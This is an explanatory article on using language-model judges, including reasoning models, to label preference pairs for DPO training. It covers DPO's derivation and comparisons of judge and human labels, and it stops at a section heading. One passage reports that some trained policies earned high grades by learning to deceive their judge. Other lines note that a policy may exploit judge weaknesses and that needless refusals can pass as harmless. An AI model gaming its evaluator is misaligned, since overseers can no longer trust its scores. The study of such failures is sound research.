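# Using a reasoning model as the preference judge for DPO: can a written prompt say what good output is?

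## How does a judge's verdict become a DPO training label?

A chat model first learns to continue text from a very large corpus and then to imitate example answers. After both stages, its answers to the same request still vary a good deal in quality. Preference training narrows that range using preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same request, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and one as worse (the rejected answer). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones.

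Paid human labellers, or a scoring model trained on their choices, used to do the marking. Developers can instead give the task to a second language model, called the judge, along with a judge prompt, which is a set of written instructions that states the criteria and the output format. The judge may be a reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer.

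The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave a language model two answers to a harmful request, marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, then recorded which answer it picked. They combined 182,831 of these harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained a scoring model on the mixture. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO in May 2023 and tested it mainly on human labels. That October, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade four answers to each of 63,967 instructions, which gave 340,025 pairs. The researchers also trained a scoring model on these labels. Later developers used labels of this kind directly in DPO.

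Bai and colleagues had a reason for the change besides cost. Training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels, and nobody can read that many and summarise what they jointly reward, whereas anyone can read a short list of principles. But a human labeller who notices a fault that the guidelines omit can still vote against the answer, and that judgement becomes part of the training data. A model judge fills the same gap with whatever habits it learned in its own training. The judge prompt now has to define good output, as thousands of human labels used to, and the question is how much of that definition can be written down.

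### One request, from sampling to storage

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) illustrate judging with a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. In a DPO pipeline, the policy (the model being trained) first answers such a request several times. The answers differ because a language model draws each token (a word or part of one) at random according to its probabilities. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, which documents a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) drew four answers per request. Suppose one answer reads "Dolphin and shark" and another reads "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins."

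A program now fills in a template with the judge prompt, the request and the two answers, usually under neutral names such as Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge generates one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so the final verdict depends on the judge's reasoning as well as on the answers. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) formally defines a judge by the token sequence it produces and a fixed set of possible verdicts. That set may contain only "A is better" and "B is better", or it may add a tie, an "unclear" option or several degrees of preference. The judge prompt specifies a format for the verdict so that the program can find it. In the ocean example, the format is a single letter inside double square brackets.

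Mahan and colleagues print the reasoning of two judges on this pair. A judge they had trained on preference data noted that B had more detail but named three species when the request asked for two, and it chose A. The judge without that training credited B with a more comprehensive list that could be more helpful. Both are defensible readings of "helpful". A policy trained on many labels of the first kind would learn to do exactly what the request asks, while a policy trained on many of the second kind would learn to add more.

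Once the program has the verdict, it stores a record with three fields: the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Standard DPO uses nothing else, so all it keeps from the judge's reasoning is which answer was preferred. When Bai and colleagues had their judge give its verdict without reasoning, they trained the scoring model on the probabilities behind the verdict, for instance 70 percent for A, and got much better results than with all-or-nothing labels. When the judge reasoned first, the reasoning had usually already settled on an answer, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They found that limiting these to the range from 40 to 60 percent worked best.

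Most pipelines label all the pairs before training begins. In online DPO, the setting of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a judge labels new pairs of answers from the current policy during training.

### The learned reward model, and how DPO does without it

Before DPO, developers turned labels into training in two steps. They first trained a learned reward model, which is a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a request $x$. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons published in 1952:

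$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller marks $y_1$ as better than $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training sets the reward model's parameters to maximize the probability of the labels in the data.

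In the second step, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to maximize its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The starting model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, and most papers call it the reference model. A number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. This step takes a lot of compute because the policy has to keep generating answers for the reward model to score.

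Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result about this second step. For any reward function, the policy that best balances reward against drift has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the probability that the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives to each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can use this recipe directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

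$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same request, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. The formula then gives the probability of a label in terms of two language models, with no separate reward. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the labels, much as they used to fit the reward model. The restraint on drift remains, but as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it now enters implicitly, through the starting model in the formula.

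### The DPO loss and a worked example

The loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. DPO builds it from one log-ratio per answer, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model on that answer:

$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss compares the log-ratios of the two answers in each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

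- $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for "win") and $y_l$ the rejected answer (l for "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training changes. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities.
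- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, which stays fixed.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive if the policy now gives the answer more probability than the starting model did, and negative if it gives less.
- $\beta$ is the same number as before and scales the difference between the two log-ratios.
- $\sigma$ turns the scaled difference, the margin, into the probability that the policy implicitly gives to the judge's label.

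Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the probability of the label is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the probability is 0.5. The loss at that point is 0.693, so it has fallen only a little even though the probabilities of both answers have changed considerably.

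Liu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5, which gives a margin of 1.5, a probability of 0.818 and a loss of 0.201 with the same log-ratios. With a larger $\beta$, the model can fit the labels while departing less from the starting model.

Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how strongly each pair updates the policy. The update is weighted by the probability that the policy still gives to the opposite label, which in the example is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426, so the weight shrinks as the policy comes to match the label. If the judge had marked this pair the other way round, the margin would be −0.3, the loss 0.854 and the weight 0.574. A mistaken label can therefore change the policy more than a correct one. The formula has no term for whether the judge was right or how sure it was.

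### Comparing answers or scoring them

The ocean example used pairwise judging, in which the judge receives both answers at once. In pointwise judging, it receives one answer and scores it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both forms, along with a variant that gives the judge a trusted reference answer to compare against. The work of pairwise judging grows quickly with the number of answers, since four answers make six pairs and eight make 28, while pointwise judging needs only one score per answer. But pointwise judging may miss small differences between two answers, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when developers replace the judge model.

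The two forms can also give contradictory judgements of the same answers, as *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes, so the choice of form helps determine what counts as "better" in a data set. Cui and colleagues combined the two by putting all four answers into one prompt and having GPT-4 give each its own score. They suspected that this let GPT-4 compare the answers and score them more consistently.

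A judge's scores must be turned into pairs of chosen and rejected answers before DPO can use them, as described in *LLM-jp-4*. Liu and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to give a brief justification and then a rating from 1 to 10 based on six criteria (usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity). They also told it to mark down repetition and filler. They took the highest-scoring of the four answers as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. To limit length bias, they dropped pairs in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. For safety requests they used a second prompt and a five-point scale. The smaller of their two models trained on 154,561 pairs, all but about 1,200 of them labeled using the first prompt, which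 contained only the six criteria and a few lines of instruction.

Selection rules like these also help define a good answer, but they aren't in the judge prompt, so someone who read only the prompt would miss them. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar pipeline with no human labels, in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored four candidates and a pair needed a score gap of at least 1.0. The developers also required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, and took the next-best candidate if the top one failed this test. The team behind the first pipeline instead filtered out pairs with large differences in length.

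### What happens to ties

The DPO loss needs a winner and a loser, so it can't use ties, which are common. *CantoneseLLM v2* compared answers written under a plain instruction with answers written under one that asked for more length, and 25.9 percent of the comparisons were ties.

The judge declares some ties outright. Others come from a check for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues ran the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only if both runs agreed. Otherwise they recorded a tie. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) applies the same check to DPO data. Of the 382 pairs that the judge labelled twice, 75 got different verdicts and were excluded. The other 307 became preference pairs, with 240 used for training and 67 held out for testing.

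When the judge gives scores, a tie for first or last place is harmless. Liu and colleagues picked one of the top-scoring answers at random as the chosen answer and up to two of the lowest-scoring ones as rejected. If all four answers scored the same, they dropped the request because it didn't meet the minimum score gap.

*FinTrace* (2026), which studies models that call financial data tools, uses a stricter rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each of the model's action sequences with a reference sequence, and the developers kept the pair only if the reference won. The developers had therefore fixed the label in advance, and the judge's verdict only determined whether the pair was kept.

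Discarding ties does little harm when the answers are equally good, but when they differ in a way that the judge prompt does not mention, the policy gets no training on that difference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) modifies DPO so that tied pairs can stay in the data.

### How to read an agreement figure

The usual check on a judge is agreement, the share of items on which its label matches one from another source (*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2024). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing who supplied the other labels. Mahan and colleagues, for instance, measured 52.25 percent agreement on UltraFeedback data for an untrained judge built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which gave its verdicts without reasoning. The labels in that data came from GPT-4, so the figure measures agreement with another judge, not with people.

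A judge that guessed would agree with people on about 50 percent of pairs with two possible labels, and on about 33 percent if a tie were a third option. Zheng and colleagues reported that the 2023 version of GPT-4 agreed with people on 85 percent of pairs when they excluded ties and 66 percent when they included them. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement expected from guessing, then divide the remainder by the largest possible improvement on guessing. With two equally common labels, 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

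A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on how difficult the pairs are. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries, two people agreed on 65 percent of the pairs if the systems behind them were close in quality, and on 87 percent if one was plainly worse. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67 and 85 percent of the same two sets. A figure of 67 percent may therefore be about as high as human labels allow when the systems are close in quality. Published figures are also of limited help to developers who want DPO labels, because most come from tests of judges that rank finished models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* notes a lack of such tests for judges that label large training sets.

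## Can a prompted judge replace a learned reward model or human labellers?

A more direct test than measuring agreement between labels is to train one model on a judge's labels and another on human labels, then ask people which model gives better answers. Researchers at Google ran that test in 2023 and found almost no difference on two tasks and an advantage for the judge's labels on a third. Later comparisons also mostly favour the judge's labels, but few change only the labels, and several use another judge to score the results.

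### Where each source gets its standard

A learned reward model picks up regularities from many thousands of human choices, including some that the labellers could not have explained. A prompted judge usually has only the written criteria and its own training to go on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes using a judge as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that a model does. Whether the replacement works depends on how closely the model's probability matches the person's, and on how the mismatch affects the trained model.

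Mahan and colleagues compared a prompted judge with learned reward models, all built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the judge agreed with the label 67.75 percent of the time, even though it reasoned first and took a majority vote over 32 attempts. The learned reward models reached 73 to 74 percent after training on about 61,000 pairs. GPT-4 had supplied the labels, so the reward models had partly learned GPT-4's preferences, which the judge prompt did not describe.

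The learned reward models did much worse on pairs unlike their training data. On those pairs, a judge that Mahan and colleagues had trained on preference labels beat the reward models by 10 to 45 percent but beat the judge that was only prompted by just 2 to 6 percent, so the prompted judge did better than the reward models. Developers have good reason to train a reward model if they have many labels for a stable kind of request, and to write a prompt if they are moving into a new kind.

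### Cost, speed and revision

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 at the time and $0.67 with a human labeller. The GPT-4 figure covers two runs, one for each order of the summaries, with about 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning in each. The human figure is based on a commercial rate of about $0.11 per 50 words read. Neither figure includes the cost of training labellers or setting up the pipeline.

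Labelling a whole data set costs much less with a prompted judge than with human labellers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used GPT-4o to score answers to about 271,000 requests for the 8B model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this scoring cost about $10,000, or roughly 4 cents per preference pair. Human labels at $0.67 each would have cost about $180,000, and that rate is for comparing two short summaries, while GPT-4o scored four full answers per request.

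Low cost also makes the labelling criteria easier to revise. A developer who decides that answers have become too long can edit the judge prompt and relabel the stored answers. With human labels, the developer has to write new guidelines, brief the labellers again and pay for another round. A learned reward model then needs retraining on the new labels.

Once trained, though, a reward model takes little compute to run, because it outputs a number without writing anything. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward model or judge has to score every new answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used four machines with eight graphics processors each to train a policy and another four just to run the reasoning judge. In DPO with stored pairs, the judge labels each pair once, so the compute it needs matters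 much less.

### The same pairs with human and judge labels

Lee and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already labelled, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Google's PaLM 2 Large acted as the judge and labelled the same pairs. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the judge's labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a small policy against each. Using the human labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and using the judge's labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Three human raters then evaluated the policies' answers for each of about 2,000 items.

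| Task and measure | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred the policy trained on judge labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue. The length correction estimates how often a policy would win if both answers were equally long. It lowers the summary figures for both policies because both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, averaging over 160 characters compared with 132.

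The judge's labels did not match the human ones especially well. Lee and colleagues tested the reward models on held-out human labels, and the one trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on the judge's labels on every task: 79.3 against 74.2 percent for summaries, 76.0 against 67.8 for helpful dialogue and 72.1 against 69.7 for harmless dialogue. Raters still liked the resulting policies about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue. The researchers point out that the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so part of the lead in accuracy may reflect the habits of one group of labellers.

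The harmlessness result is the most favourable to a written prompt. The judge prompt consisted of two sentences and two worked examples, and the policy trained on the judge's labels gave harmless answers more often than the one trained on over 40,000 human labels. But the raters only marked each answer as harmless or harmful, so a needless refusal would have counted as a success.

The experiment is also limited because it used reinforcement learning, not DPO, on models that are now old. In addition, a language model helped choose which saved version of each policy went to the human raters. Even so, the experiment is unusually well controlled because the human and judge labels covered the same pairs.

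### DPO on 14 data sets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on 14 preference data sets, and averaged each result over six categories of benchmarks. The starting model averaged 56.8. The best data set with model-made labels, UltraFeedback, raised the average to 61.0, while the best human-labelled one, HH-RLHF, raised it to 58.1.

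These data sets also differ in requests, answers and size, so the labels alone don't explain the 2.9-point gap. The closest comparison is AlpacaFarm, which has one version with human labels and another with GPT-4 labels. The human version led to a score of 56.2 and the GPT-4 version to 56.9. But the GPT-4 version had twice as many pairs, and neither result is far from the starting score.

Human-labelled datasets also differ widely. Training on votes collected in 2024 by Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. In HelpSteer, people scored separate qualities of each answer, and training on its 9,270 pairs gave a score of 58.0, almost the same as training on HH-RLHF's 158,530. UltraFeedback also has separate scores for each quality, and averaging them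 worked slightly better than using its single overall score (61.0 against 60.3). Explicit criteria therefore appear to help human labellers too, so they may account for some of the apparent advantage of model judges.

### What happens without the learned reward model

Judge labels alone do not make a reward model unnecessary. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on the judge's labels, then used it to train the policy. They also trained a policy without a reward model by having the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same small judge. People preferred the policy trained with direct scoring to the starting model 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the policy trained with a reward model. When people compared the two policies, they preferred the one trained with direct scoring 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent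 after correcting for length.

The researchers' explanation is that a reward model becomes less reliable during training because it learned from the policy's earlier answers, and the new ones look less and less like those. A prompted judge has no such training set for the policy to drift away from, although it may have other weaknesses that the policy can exploit.

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on identical preference data. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model, which DPO does not have. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, with better results on coding, safety and reasoning but worse results on truthfulness. PPO also trains on answers the policy generates during training, so the comparison does not show how much of this small lead comes from the reward model.

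### Published recipes

For most of its preference pairs, *Tulu 3* collected four answers to each request from different models. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model in the sense used here, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and *Tulu 3* drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

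Before choosing GPT-4o, the developers had five judges label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback requests and answers, then trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. The models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Because the differences were small, price and convenience also influenced the choice. The developers also took requests from existing data sets, including the human-labelled HelpSteer2, and used their own pipeline to make new answers and labels. Models trained on the new versions did better than those trained on the originals, but the answers had changed as well as the labels, so this is evidence for the whole pipeline and not for the judge alone.

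Nearly 20,000 of the *Tulu 3* pairs did not need a judge because the way they were made determined which answer was rejected. GPT-4o rewrote a request so that one of its constraints no longer applied. An answer to the rewritten request broke a constraint in the original, so it became the rejected answer.

The LLM-jp-4 and CantoneseLLM v2 pipelines, both from 2026, also rely on a judge's scores. OpenAI's deliberative alignment applies the idea to safety training by giving the judge the company's written safety specification, which works like a rubric. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite the method as a successful use of reasoning models as judges, but it does not use DPO on stored pairs.

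### Pairs that need no judge

Geng and colleagues built preference pairs without judging which answer was better. They kept the *Tulu 3* requests and the same 8B starting model, but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original judge-labelled data raised it to 63.0.

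The 3B model was about as capable as the model in training, so there was little to gain from imitating its answers. The researchers' "delta learning" hypothesis is that DPO can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what the model in training already produces. In their illustration, a model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1, because the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones in having more headings. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1.

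Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model's parameters and the ideal ones, so that a higher value means a more accurate model. The student has $\alpha_0$, the better teacher $\alpha_c$ and the weaker teacher $\alpha_r$. The useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

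This expression depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either of them is. Two poor teachers can therefore improve a better student, as long as their mistakes do not reinforce the student's own. The proof shows that they usually don't when the models have many parameters.

To test whether a judge would improve on the rule "the larger model wins", the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5 percent of the pairs. Training on its labels gave a benchmark average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the rule.

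However, pairing a 72B model's answers with those of a 32B or 14B model made the policy worse than it was before training. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the policy's own, and the researchers suspect that DPO taught the policy to avoid good behaviour in the rejected answers. Otherwise, performance rose with the quality gap up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off.

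The Allen Institute for AI later also used pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, with no judge, for its Olmo 3 models. Preferring the stronger model's output works when "better" mostly means "more capable", which is also what most of these benchmarks measure. But a larger model does not necessarily match a particular company's tone more closely, or keep its answer short when a short answer is enough. In the request for two ocean animals, model size does not settle whether a third animal is a bonus or a mistake, but a written criterion can.

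### When a judge also evaluates the result

The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the same judge infrastructure is used for both cheap preference data and large-scale evaluation. If one judge labels the training data and then grades the trained model, a bias toward confident or heavily formatted answers is trained into the model and then raises its score. Human labels would look worse in comparison simply because people do not share that bias.

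| Work | Source of the labels | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | People or PaLM 2 | Human raters, after a language model helped select the policies |
| Ivison and colleagues | People, web votes, or models including GPT-4 | 11 benchmarks, including two versions of AlpacaEval |
| *Tulu 3*, test of five judges | GPT and Llama models | 12 benchmark scores, including AlpacaEval |
| Geng and colleagues | Model size or GPT-4o | 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 |
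| Liu, Yu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, through smaller judges trained on its labels | gpt-oss-120b |

AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers, so it could favour UltraFeedback in the tests by Ivison and colleagues. Leaving out their instruction-following category, which includes AlpacaEval, reduces UltraFeedback's lead over HH-RLHF from 2.9 points to about 2.1, so a shared judge cannot explain most of the lead. The other AlpacaEval results show no clear bias towards GPT-4's labels. In the *Tulu 3* test, training on GPT-4 Turbo's labels gave a score of 20.6, and training on Llama 3.1 405B's labels gave 21.5. Training on Geng and colleagues' judge-free pairs gave 36.1, compared with 32.8 for the original data with GPT-4o's labels.

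Liu, Yu and colleagues used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, in both training and evaluation to keep their comparison between judges controlled. It scored the examples used to train smaller judges, the smaller judges trained the policies, and gpt-oss-120b then graded those policies on 1,000 new requests. Some policies got very high grades by learning to deceive the judge. Those grades are not evidence that people would prefer the answers, and a developer who wants that evidence needs human raters.

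### Dividing the work

Developers can use different sources of labels for different pairs. Constitutional AI divided the work by subject, using human labels for helpfulness and a model's labels for harmlessness, where the rules were more explicit. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) divides it by example. A language model makes the initial labels, and people annotate only selected cases. The aim is to match the alignment that full human annotation would give, with far less human effort.

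Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both, and the resulting policy beat the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent using human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant. However, both sets of labels covered the same data, so the AI labels added no new pairs. The 2026 review describes newer statistical work that treats AI labels as plentiful but biased and uses a small set of human labels to recover what people prefer, with guarantees on how well this can work.

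The case for human labels is strongest where mistakes are serious and the relevant judgement is hard to write down. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained experts who follow strict labelling policies as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. These experts still apply written criteria, but they can recognise cases that the criteria do not cover.

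## Does reasoning before the verdict make better labels?

A judge that reasons before its verdict usually labels more pairs correctly when one answer contains an error it can check, such as a wrong calculation or a broken instruction. The gain is much smaller, and sometimes absent, when the label records which answer people liked. Published results are hard to compare because "reasoning" covers three different practices:

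- A developer can ask any chat model to explain itself before it decides. This changes only the judge prompt and is known as chain-of-thought prompting.
- A developer can use a reasoning model as it comes. Its makers taught it to work through problems at length, but usually not to judge.
- A developer can train a judge to reason about pairs whose labels are already known.

### Asking a chat model to explain itself

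Mahan and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking their small Llama judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its agreement with the UltraFeedback labels rose by 15.5 points, to 67.75 percent. On RewardBench, a public test made of pairs with a known better answer, its accuracy rose from 60.60 to 75.18 percent.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that judges often do worse at scoring answers when they explain first. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models, all from 2024 and none of them reasoning models. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 9, either at once or after a brief explanation. The researchers averaged the nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and used that average to compare answers. On that measure, the judges did better without an explanation in 30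 of 40 comparisons.

Writing an explanation first narrows the judge's score distribution. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of an 8, and gives the other answer 90 and 10 percent. The averages are 7.4 and 7.1, so the first answer scores slightly higher. If the judge first writes an explanation that calls both answers solid, nearly all the probability may move to 7 for both, leaving almost no difference. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers, rescaled to 0–1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Bai and colleagues had observed the same narrowing in 2022.

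Asking the small Llama judge for an explanation lowered its accuracy on RewardBench. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 72.7 percent using average scores, and from 72.2 to 69.6 percent using only the most likely score. A DPO pipeline that uses only the printed score therefore loses less accuracy by asking for an explanation, but its judge is less accurate to begin with.

When the judges had to pick one of two answers directly, the small models mostly did worse without an explanation. Prometheus 2, a 7B model built for judging, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent on human-labelled pairs. GPT-4o did slightly better without an explanation on RewardBench and slightly worse on the human-labelled pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a judge, so a weak model gains more from reasoning than it loses through the narrower distribution.

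### Using a reasoning model as it comes

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with their reasoning switched on or off, which allows a comparison with the same model and the same prompt. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three small versions on RewardBench, showing every pair in both orders. They also gave the non-reasoning judge other kinds of help. The results for the 4B model, in percent correct, were:

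| Judge setup | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1× |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4× |
| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8× |

Reasoning added an average of about 10.5 points across the four categories, while seven worked examples added 4.5 points and used more than four times the compute. Easy chat pairs left almost no room for improvement. The gains came from maths and code, where the judge can work out the answer itself, and from hard chat pairs, where the better answer is less obvious.

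Safety was the exception, with the rubric beating reasoning by more than seven points. The rubric defined what counts as a correct refusal and when a refusal is a fault. A judge can't infer these parts of a company's safety policy by reasoning longer about two answers. With the 1.7B model, reasoning left safety accuracy at about 72 percent, while the rubric raised it to 84.

Reasoning did not make very small models reliable judges. With reasoning on or off, the 0.6B model scored below 50 percent on hard chat and safety pairs, which is worse than guessing.

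Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4B judge kept its verdict after an irrelevant change. When they swapped the order of the answers, it kept its verdict 91.3 percent of the time with reasoning and 83.4 percent without. When they added a sentence claiming that 90 percent of people preferred one answer, the figures were 91.8 and 86.6 percent. A judge can be consistently wrong, so these figures don't show that reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate. But a more consistent judge leaves more pairs to train on in a pipeline that discards pairs with conflicting verdicts.

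### Teaching a judge with its own reasoning

Early methods for training a judge to reason, from 2024, started with labeled pairs and trained the judge on reasoning it had written itself. In GenRM, the version by Mahan and colleagues, the judge wrote reasoning and a verdict for each pair, and the researchers kept the attempts whose verdict matched the label. Training the judge to imitate those attempts left its score on UltraFeedback about the same, at 67.4 percent. They then trained the judge with DPO, using reasoning that led to the right verdict as the chosen text for each pair and reasoning that led to the wrong one as the rejected text. That raised the score to 73.9 percent.

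DPO here trains the judge and not the policy, and what it compares is two pieces of reasoning about the same two answers.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, used the same idea for a judge called Con-J, which an earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), had already described. They built it from a 7B Qwen2 model in three steps:

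1. The judge writes eight judgements of each pair. If it always favours the same answer, there is nothing to contrast, so the researchers also tell it which answer is better, once truthfully and once falsely, and have it write a matching judgement each time.
2. A program compares the verdicts with human labels and matches right judgements with wrong ones.
3. DPO trains the judge on these pairs, with a small additional reward for imitating the right judgements.

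Accuracy on maths answers rose from 63.4 to 85.0 percent, while imitation alone reached only 64.2 percent. The researchers attribute this to right and wrong judgements sharing most of their wording. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" may be correct for one pair and wrong for the next, so a judge that only imitates good examples learns the phrase but not when to use it.

Con-J did about as well on ordinary test pairs when it was trained to give verdicts without reasons as when it was trained to give both, but the reasons helped when the training labels were misleading. Ye and colleagues altered the maths data so that the chosen answer was always the wordier one, then tested on pairs where the better answer was shorter. Con-J got 58.7 percent of those pairs right with reasons and 47.1 percent without.

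### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

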